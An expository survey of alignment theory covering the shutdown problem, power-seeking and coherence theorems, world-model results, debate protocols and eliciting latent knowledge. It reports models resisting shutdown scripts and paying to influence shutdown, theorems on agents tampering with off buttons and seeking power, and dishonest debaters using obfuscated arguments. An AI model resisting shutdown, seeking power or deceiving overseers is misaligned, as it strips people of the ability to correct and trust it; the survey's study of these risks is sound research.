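The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent collects ten coins in one long run, nine in another, and five in a short run. A useful agent prefers ten coins to nine. If it were indifferent between the short run and each of the long runs, it would have to be indifferent between the two long runs as well. So it must have a preference between the short run and at least one of the long runs, and the First Theorem applies where that preference matters.

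According to the Third Theorem, patient agents will accept a loss now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses. This is an uncomfortable trade-off because patience is part of what makes an agent good at long projects.

Thornley's theorems imply that anyone who wants to be sure an agent won't tamper with the shutdown button has to make it violate at least one of his conditions. He reports that he took a quick look and found none that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate with clear benefits for safety. He does not claim to have proved the shutdown problem unsolvable, and researchers can use the theorems to see where to look for a solution.

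### Agents that do not care how long they run

The coin example assumes that the agent either prefers one option or is exactly indifferent. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption, which philosophers call completeness. An agent can instead have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains when either option improves slightly. Someone who can't choose between two careers, for example, usually still can't when one salary rises by a dollar. If the agent has gaps between the short run and both long runs, it can prefer ten coins to nine and still have no preference about how long it runs. The dispute over coherence theorems is partly about whether a competent agent can have incomplete preferences.

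*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) explains and tests the resulting design, "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is the course of events up to shutdown. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. In a predictable environment, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can for that length.

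In an uncertain world, each action usually leaves some chance of a run of any length. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions then imply a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent adds up a plan's value at each possible length without multiplying by the probability of that length. It therefore gains nothing by making a longer run more likely, and would not give anything up to do so. Thornley argues, but does not prove, that this keeps the agent useful and easy to shut down.

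Ignoring these probabilities can lead an agent to choose a much worse plan. Suppose an agent will almost certainly shut down after one step, with only a 0.1% chance of lasting for two. Plan A is worth 5 in either case, while plan B is worth nothing after one step and 11 after two. The rule adds the values for both lengths, giving A 10 and B 11, so the agent chooses B even though A's expected value is 5 and B's is about 0.01. Designers can weight the lengths unequally, but the weights must not track the probabilities, or the agent would again have a reason to influence those probabilities.

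Cullen and colleagues train the agent with a reward function called DReST. The agent repeatedly plays in the same small world but cannot remember which lengths it chose before. In round i, a coin of value c earns it

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of times the agent has chosen the current length before, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short run in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the reward formula multiplies a short run's reward by 0.81 and a long run's by about 1.23. The agent does best by varying its choice, and without a memory it can only do so at random.

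An earlier proof shows that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises both usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, had tested the method on simple agents in a single grid of squares. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, counting rotated and reflected versions. They also trained a language model to choose among written options.

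| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms. The two networks were 11% and 18% more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random behaviour reduced overfitting.

These tests only check the pattern of choices that the training rewards. A forum post with later results, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes a more relevant experiment, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. DReST training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to at most 1%. The narrow training therefore generalised,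 but not completely, since a fully neutral agent would never pay. The models were also small, and they were answering prompts rather than acting as agents in the middle of a long project.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad rejects the condition that the agent doesn't care about having tampered with the button, at least after someone has asked it to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Thornley's agent decides without having received a request. A request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would distinguish tampering after a request from tampering without one.

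Thornley argued that training agents specifically to dislike tampering would be difficult. Thorstad replies that such training is needed only if the agent would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop. He is right that the theorem doesn't show that the agent would be willing to do this. However, his solution requires the agent to care about human wishes already, and the button is meant to work when designers have failed to make it care.

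He also argues that POST makes agents less useful. In one of the grids used by Cullen and colleagues, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent always takes the 4, while a neutral agent chooses between the two lengths at random and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 51, but the neutral agent would still score 1.0 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to the usual meaning of usefulness. Outside such grids, an agent can seldom fix its exact lifespan, so a neutral agent would seldom have to choose at random, but ignoring the probabilities of different lifespans could still make it less useful.

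Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published in 2023. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Suppose that one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function, which makes a sufficiently patient agent avoid shutdown. If there are many such states, most of the possible functions favour staying on. Thorstad objects that agents carry lessons over to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

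Experiments partly support him. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models that a script would shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. A prompt telling them to allow shutdown lowered the rates to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively, and the most emphatic wording lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain much of the behaviour. But interrupting a maths quiz causes no serious harm, so the results cannot show what a model would do if shutdown had much greater consequences.

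### Other designs since 2024

Some researchers have reversed the third requirement of 2015 and want the agent to seek its own shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a simple version from 2016, in which being off has zero reward and every other state has a negative reward. An agent that knows its environment then shuts down as soon as it can. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, treats this as a tripwire, because an AI that learned to escape human control would use its freedom to switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had identified the danger that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this danger is not so serious.

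*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sets out what a proof of safety for this approach would have to assume. The AI sits inside two barriers and can reach its shutdown button by breaking through the inner one. The proof would assume that designers anticipate every dangerous capability, and that the AI's abilities grow gradually enough for it to break the inner barrier before it becomes dangerous. The AI must then press the button. People must also not ignore this warning and carry on, which no choice of utility function for the AI can guarantee.

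*Corrigibility Transformation* changes an existing goal so that the agent acts as if it could reject a shutdown request without penalty, but accepts the request when it comes. The method meets the 2015 requirements except the one about helpers, for which the paper offers an extension. Aran Nayebi's 2025 proposal instead divides the agent's goal into strictly ranked parts: deference to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the assigned task. Nayebi proves guarantees for versions of the off-switch game with several steps and incomplete information, but these depend on training the parts accurately enough.

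*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents will normally treat their goals as settled and so lack the uncertainty that deference requires. It accepts that incomplete preferences would avoid this problem. It also discusses Paul Christiano's more optimistic view that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility stable, but it has no theorem to decide between the two views.

### Whether the two literatures build on each other

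The reference lists show that computer scientists and philosophers know each other's work on shutdown. What they take from it varies:

| Work | Field | Earlier shutdown work it discusses | What it takes from that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Computer science | Soares and colleagues; Orseau and Armstrong | The problem, with a new model |
| Thornley, 2024 | Philosophy | Twelve works from both fields | The problem, with new conditions and proofs |
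| Neth, 2025 | Philosophy | The off-switch game | The model, as an object of criticism |
| Cullen and colleagues, 2026 | Machine learning and philosophy | Most of the proposals above | Thornley's condition and the DReST reward |
| Thorstad, 2026 | Philosophy | Both literatures | The theorems and training results, as objects of criticism |

Thornley cites nearly all the main computer science papers and explains in a footnote how his theorems go beyond those of 2015. But he proves them from his own conditions without relying on the earlier theorems, so by the test of reuse his work is a fresh start on a shared problem. The work by Cullen and colleagues does depend on a philosopher's result, because the DReST reward trains agents to satisfy POST.

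Computer scientists are also beginning to combine the two approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds shutdown instructions to a game in which a robot learns what a human wants, and defines the shutdown problem in almost the same three parts as Thornley does. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which introduces a way to test for shutdown resistance, cites Thornley alongside Soares and colleagues. Such citations show that experimenters know about the philosophical work, but not that their experiments depend on it.

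### Competing definitions and missing results

These results are hard to combine because they use different definitions of success, and a proof that satisfies one may fail another. Soares and colleagues require the agent to keep its helpers under control, while Thornley deliberately leaves helpers out. Carey and Everitt require the agent to keep people informed. Thorstad requires obedience only when the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe, and allows the agent to encourage its own shutdown in that case. Both Thornley and Soares and colleagues forbid an agent to cause its own shutdown, while Goldstein and Robinson make that its goal.

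The negative results are more secure because they concern particular designs. A fixed reward for shutdown cannot stay balanced as the agent's prospects change, and the 2015 form of utility indifference does not protect helpers or prevent the coin trick. An agent that is certain of its goal won't defer to a fallible human in the off-switch game. An agent that meets Thornley's six conditions and has a preference about the button will tamper with it. Researchers can escape each result by giving up an assumption, and they now know which assumptions they could give up.

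No proposal has yet shown that a capable trained agent will both leave its shutdown button alone and make sure that the systems it builds can be shut down. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much effort the agent should spend on the second task. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might waste resources checking it repeatedly, whereas an indifferent agent would spend nothing. They left open how much it should spend, and neither Thornley's theorems nor the off-switch game settles the question.

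## Theorems about goal-directed agents

Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem requires an agent that is competent despite having incomplete preferences. Papers and posts on AI safety had often claimed that theorems rule out such an agent, because an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values. Other theorems seemed to show that capable agents seek power, or that they must have learned how their world works. Such results would be valuable because they would also apply to machines that nobody has built. Critics have mostly disputed the conclusions people drew from the theorems, not the proofs, so a correction succeeds only if it reaches the people who rely on those conclusions.

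### Trading in a circle

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the standard example. A shopper prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. She starts with an apple and pays a dealer a cent to swap it for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She now has an apple again and three cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

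Philosophers use money-pump arguments to defend the axioms behind expected utility. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* requires the victim to be otherwise rational and to know in advance which offers she will face, because someone who foresaw the whole series of trades might refuse the first one. If she still ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, her preferences are at fault.

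AI safety researchers had appealed to theorems supposedly showing that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that is worse than another available one. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the usual candidates shows this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy certain axioms, and Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form. Neither theorem covers what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom. Money-pump arguments do, but as Thornley notes, they are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false.

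Thornley's main target is the argument for completeness. Suppose a musician can't rank her present job against a job in law, and still can't if the music job pays slightly less. She swaps music for law, since she has no preference against it, and then swaps law for the lower-paid music job, so she ends up in the same job for less money. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having given up the better-paid music job, she refuses the lower-paid one and stays in law. This policy never makes her act against a preference, because she has none between law and either music job.

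One commenter under the post replied that the theorems are obviously real and relevant to coherence. He or she found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that had incomplete preferences and didn't seem very dumb. Thornley did not object to calling the theorems relevant and said he was working on an example. Another commenter suggested a machine that copies human values, including their gaps, or one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

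A more technical reply combined a money pump with the complete class theorem, a result from statistics about which decision rules are not dominated by others, in an attempt to supply the missing theorem. Thornley answered that the money pump rules out only circular preferences. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. These preferences aren't circular, but they aren't transitive either, and expected utility requires transitivity. The complete class theorem can't supply what is missing because it assumes numerical values for outcomes, which already require complete and transitive preferences.

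Thornley is right about what the theorems state. This doesn't settle whether advanced AI will maximise expected utility, and he says himself that agents trained in a standard way might turn out to be representable as expected utility maximisers. A money pump argument needs only one possible situation in which the agent loses. That may be enough to show that a preference is irrational, but a machine that never faces the situation loses nothing, so a prediction about real machines also needs evidence about what their training rewards. The correction has led to new results, since incomplete preferences became the basis of the shutdown proposal that Cullen and colleagues later tested. But it came late, after the AI safety community had been discussing coherence arguments for about fifteen years, even though checking the claim took no new mathematics, only a comparison with what the theorems state.

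### Keeping options open

An agent that maximises expected utility could have any goal. Nick Bostrom and others argued that agents with very different goals would still pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalised part of this argument mathematically and was published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

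A small decision tree shows how the result works. The agent can go left, which switches it off permanently, or right, which lets it settle in either of two rooms. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the three end states have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms does in the other four, so going right is optimal for four of the six reward functions.

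The proof uses the same kind of swap as Krakovna and Kramar's later theorem about shutdown, which built on this work. Swapping the rewards for being off and for room B turns each order that favours left into a different one that favours right, so at least as many orders favour right as left, whatever the three rewards are. The orders in which room C is best add to the count for right. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting rearrangements of the rewards in this way.

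They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

E is the average over possible reward functions. V* is the most total reward the agent can get starting from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to reward at each step relative to the step before. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has power 1/2. An agent that can choose freely between two rooms has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two of these random numbers.

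For any discount rate γ, and under certain conditions on which states can be reached, an action tends to be best if the futures it leaves open include a copy of those left open by the alternative. Few environments have this symmetry. A looser condition is enough for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. These agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of places where they could stay. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possible ways to carry on, so staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

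Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only optimal behaviour in finite environments, and that it counts all rearrangements of a reward function equally, although designers usually try to choose a good one. In one of their examples, seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

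Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the need for optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result instead requires that changing a setting can redirect the decision-maker. Suppose a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses B. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice from A to B, and the procedure chooses B under five of the six settings. A procedure that always chooses A can't be redirected, so the result does not apply to it. According to the paper's abstract, many kinds of decision-making can be redirected, from optimal choice to random choice and choice informed by learning. This is a strong example of reuse because the second paper isolates the mechanism behind the first and drops assumptions that critics could reject.

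### What the count leaves out

Neither paper shows which goals training produces, and Turner came to think this was where he had gone wrong. In a footnote to a later version of the 2021 paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, he and his co-authors acknowledge assuming that a reward function reasonably describes a trained agent's goals. This is roughly true of some chess programs and false in other cases. Turner now describes reward as a signal that adjusts a network during training, much as a learning rate does, and that need not become one of the network's goals. If he is right, we may learn little about a network trained on one reward function from knowing what is optimal under most of them.

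He has written that the mistaken picture led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. A critic had called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and he told the critic that ignoring this objection was a serious error. He hasn't withdrawn the mathematics. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function, and that the 2022 paper has a chance of applying to realistic training.

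Philosophers have attacked other steps. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its basic desires were selected at random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires. He also finds some tendency to keep options open, but not one that supports most of Bostrom's list. He argues that such an agent's choices are no more likely than not to promote its own survival or gather resources. A forum critic objected that none of Gallow's models contains an action resembling those on the list, and that instrumental convergence was always about being better placed to pursue one's goals later. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve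 its goals.

In their formal results, Gallow and Turner both find that random goals favour keeping options open. They disagree about which real actions do so, and no theorem settles that. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), Gallow thinks that disempowering humanity might even close options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad starts from the claim that something can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which goes well beyond avoiding shutdown.

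He also objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. In the decision tree above, a Dreamland of ten states would contain the best reward in ten out of every twelve cases, so most reward functions would favour going left. If the count predicts behaviour, designers can solve the problem of shutdown avoidance by building Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that the ten states are much alike, counting states was never a good guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

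A defender can reply that real options, unlike sheep-counting states, differ in ways that matter to real goals. This is plausible, but it replaces the count with a claim about which goals agents have. Thorstad and Turner both arrive at questions about goals, by separate routes. Thorstad explicitly sets aside whether AI systems are well described as optimising goals at all, a question close to Turner's own second thoughts. Turner incorporated the correction into his paper, but in 2026 philosophers were still mainly debating the 2021 theorem on its original terms. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) had already listed five challenges to such theorems, though none of this work overturns the proofs.

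### A model recovered from choices

Results about an agent's knowledge depend less on its goals. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argued that an agent that performs well under a large range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues argued that an agent skilled at many goals must also have learned a model of its environment. Roboticists and others have long disputed whether a machine needs an internal model or can rely on observing the world directly.

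Their environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and never acts at random. It accepts goals made of a sequence of steps, or a choice between such sequences, with up to n steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It can use any design or training method. The theorem is that an outsider who only watches how the agent responds to goals can estimate the probability P of each transition with an error of at most

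√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n = 101 and 0.024 when n = 1,001.

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose the outsider wants to know how often a push opens a sticking door. She gives the agent an either-or goal: wave first and then have the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes, or nod first and then have it open on more than k. The agent must wave or nod before it touches the door, so its first move shows which outcome it is more likely to achieve. She repeats this with different values of k. If the door opens 30% of the time, an optimal agent nods at k = 2 and waves at k = 3. With a hundred pushes, it switches from nodding to waving between k = 29 and k = 30, which gives a much more precise estimate of the probability.

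An agent that only has to achieve its goal on the next step is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be recovered from its choices. Agents also don't need to learn about very rare transitions. Here, "contains a world model" means that the information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, so the network need not have a separate part that simulates the world.

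*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomize their actions and observe only part of their environment. Cifuentes works at Dovetail, so a different group reused the result. An agent that randomizes must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because it could reach half by deciding every bet with a coin toss, which would reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough, each with a choice between only two sequences, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

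His discussion of partly hidden worlds is a useful caution about how to interpret the theorem. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This seems absurd, but the goals refer to the real states and set no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it succeeds. It only has to get the opening bet right. If the goals were stated in terms of what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

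*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites the 2025 theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. The theorem has therefore been used outside alignment theory, but only as motivation. It does not cover open-ended language environments with infinitely many states. Where it does apply, it implies that a sufficiently general agent already has knowledge of its environment, but gives no reason to think that training a separate simulator is the best way to build such an agent.

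### Concepts that two observers share

Designers who know that a machine has a model still need a way to find things in it, and John Wentworth made this a priority in a research plan of late 2021. He thought MIRI's proof-based agents were too narrow, since they would be a poor choice for studying a bacterium, and he wanted a theory that also covered markets, animals and neural networks. The plan relies on "selection theorems", results about what evolution or training tends to produce, which the power-seeking theorems leave out. It begins with abstraction, where Wentworth hoped for an instrument that could detect the concepts in a trained network as reliably as a thermometer measures temperature. He gave the plan better than even odds of working in time. Scott Garrabrant supported it but thought MIRI's slow progress was a reason to be less hopeful.

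The most definite result so far is a set of theorems by Wentworth and David Lorell in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a variable that people don't observe directly but that helps explain what they do observe. Suppose two newspapers cover the same football match and always print the correct score, but otherwise have nothing in common. The score is a natural latent because it meets two conditions. Anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one paper by reading the other, and anyone can get it from either paper alone.

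These conditions guarantee that the concept can be translated into another observer's terms. Suppose a second observer predicts the papers equally well but explains them with a different hidden variable, M, which also makes the papers independent of each other once its value is known. When M is fixed, a reader can still get the score from either paper, and the two answers always agree. But the papers are now independent, and two independent quantities can only always agree if neither of them varies. So fixing M also fixes the score, which means that M contains the score in some form.

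Exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell show that two observations have one only if some quantity can be determined exactly from either observation and the observations are independent given that quantity. Suppose two newspapers report the score of a game, and each misprints it one time in ten. The score would still explain why they usually agree, but a reader could not be certain of it from either newspaper alone. The interesting cases are therefore usually approximate. If each newspaper printed the score twenty times with separate misprints, for example, a reader of either one could be almost certain of it.

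This work returns to the 2014 question of how to find diamond in a machine's model of the world. If diamond is a natural latent for the designers, a machine that makes the same predictions and whose own variables explain the observations in the required way must represent it somehow. But a machine more capable than its designers will predict better than they do, so the assumption of equal predictions fails in the case that worries them most. The result also guarantees only that a translation exists, and someone still has to find it inside a trained network. It is an open question whether what people value meets the conditions as well as diamond might.

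## Debate protocols and heuristic arguments

Designers who can't find a concept inside a machine might still uncover the machine's knowledge by having a second machine argue with it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system made the most useful true statements, and both systems train to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which has to be tested for each setting.

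"AI Safety via Debate" includes an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. If both debaters play well, that line is good evidence, because either would have switched to a stronger point if there had been one.

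### What a limited judge can settle

Complexity theorists classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They usually treat a problem as feasible if the number of steps is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If a machine can show it a solution to check, it can settle those in NP. If two opposed machines debate for a polynomial number of turns, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

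For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. Her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Doubling the range adds only one round.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also had no natural protocol for debates about processes that involve chance. If the debate is about a simulation with random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result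 is extremely improbable.

### Errors that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. They found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. In theory, this expanded the class of problems a judge can decide through debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

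They couldn't stop what they called obfuscated arguments. Their example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has found its factors. The honest debater shows that the number fails a reliable primality test. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

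A judge might see through this trick, because factoring is obviously harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends it with another claim chosen the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has assumed several false things without knowing which they are. The judge sees what looks like a long honest argument, because almost every step anyone checks is correct.

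Irving and others had already warned that perfect play might take too much computation. The new finding was that people could often create such situations on purpose. This also undercut the theoretical result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a judge who may use randomness can check a written proof. In that case, the debaters could just as well write out their whole arguments for a program to check.

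### Two repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover systems that behave randomly, which addresses the gap left in 2018. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

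A polynomial number of steps can still be too many. An AI may reach an answer by a short computation that only another AI can judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can judge may be far too long to produce. If that version cubes the number of steps, for instance, ten thousand steps become a trillion. The debaters would then have to explore only part of the long computation, using the short one as a guide, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

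*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses that problem by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover splits a question into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true. Suppose an argument needs a hundred claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Nobody with the debaters' computing power can improve on these estimates, and together they imply one expected error, which is enough to reject the argument. The proof uses computational indistinguishability, a concept from cryptography for things that no feasible program can tell apart.

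A dishonest estimator could also assign 99% probability to each step of a sound argument. The guarantee therefore depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. It is unclear how often this holds for important questions. Barnes and Christiano had already judged that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check.

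### Eliciting latent knowledge

Barnes and Christiano wanted to use debate to learn everything a model knows. Obfuscated arguments made them doubt that step-by-step reasoning could achieve this, since a model may know something through a learned intuition that it can't explain. The first technical report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), published in December 2021, addressed a version of this problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

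*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict normal footage even though it has inferred that the footage no longer shows what is happening. The problem is to get the model to report what it has inferred. Training it on questions people can answer isn't enough, because a model that gives whatever answer a person watching the screen would believe does as well on those questions as an honest model.

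ELK resembles the 2014 problem of finding diamond inside a machine's model of the world. Both state what is wanted rather than a result. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an index of forum posts, lists Christiano's counterexamples to some proposed solutions, posted within three weeks of the report, and the March 2022 results of a prize contest. The visitor who wrote *My Trip* thought ELK made philosophical sense but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

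### Estimates that a new argument can change

ARC next worked on a theory of educated guessing in mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians already estimate the average of a product when they know nothing about how the two quantities are related. They use the product of the averages, and revise the estimate when somebody notices a connection.

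Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. Further observations change the estimate for N = 1,000,000 as follows:

| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated number of pairs |
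|---|---|
| The two numbers are treated as independent | 5,200 |
| If x is odd, so is x + 2 | 10,500 |
| Multiples of 3 are less likely to miss both numbers than independence implies | 7,900 |
| The same is true of every larger prime | 6,900 |

The second row doubles the estimate because an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random one. In the third row, x can't leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so only a third of all numbers qualify. Assuming independence would have given (2/3)², or four ninths, so the estimate falls by a quarter.

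A revision can also be drastic. The same first step predicts 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by one and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The original probability accounted for chance but not for the possibility of an unnoticed argument.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns its best guess of the quantity. They list six properties that it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, its estimates should be consistent with any proof it is given, and an irrelevant argument should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can make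 it worse. In the table, the estimate in the second row is further from the final figure than the estimate in the first.

Logical induction also assigns probabilities to unproved statements, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would not change the probability it assigns to the twin prime conjecture in response to this argument. It would give weight to arguments of this type only after they had predicted well, whereas a heuristic estimator should give weight to a good argument immediately.

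Two of the six properties are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related, so it is hard to say whether a candidate succeeds. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) looked for a version of another familiar rule, under which a reasoner's best guess about its own later guess should equal its present guess. But in *Competing with sampling*, a November 2025 progress report from ARC, a researcher at the centre admits that it previously had no particular benchmark for its progress.

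### Competing with sampling

ARC chose random sampling as its benchmark. This is the ordinary way to estimate a network's average output, by running it on random inputs, but it works badly for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

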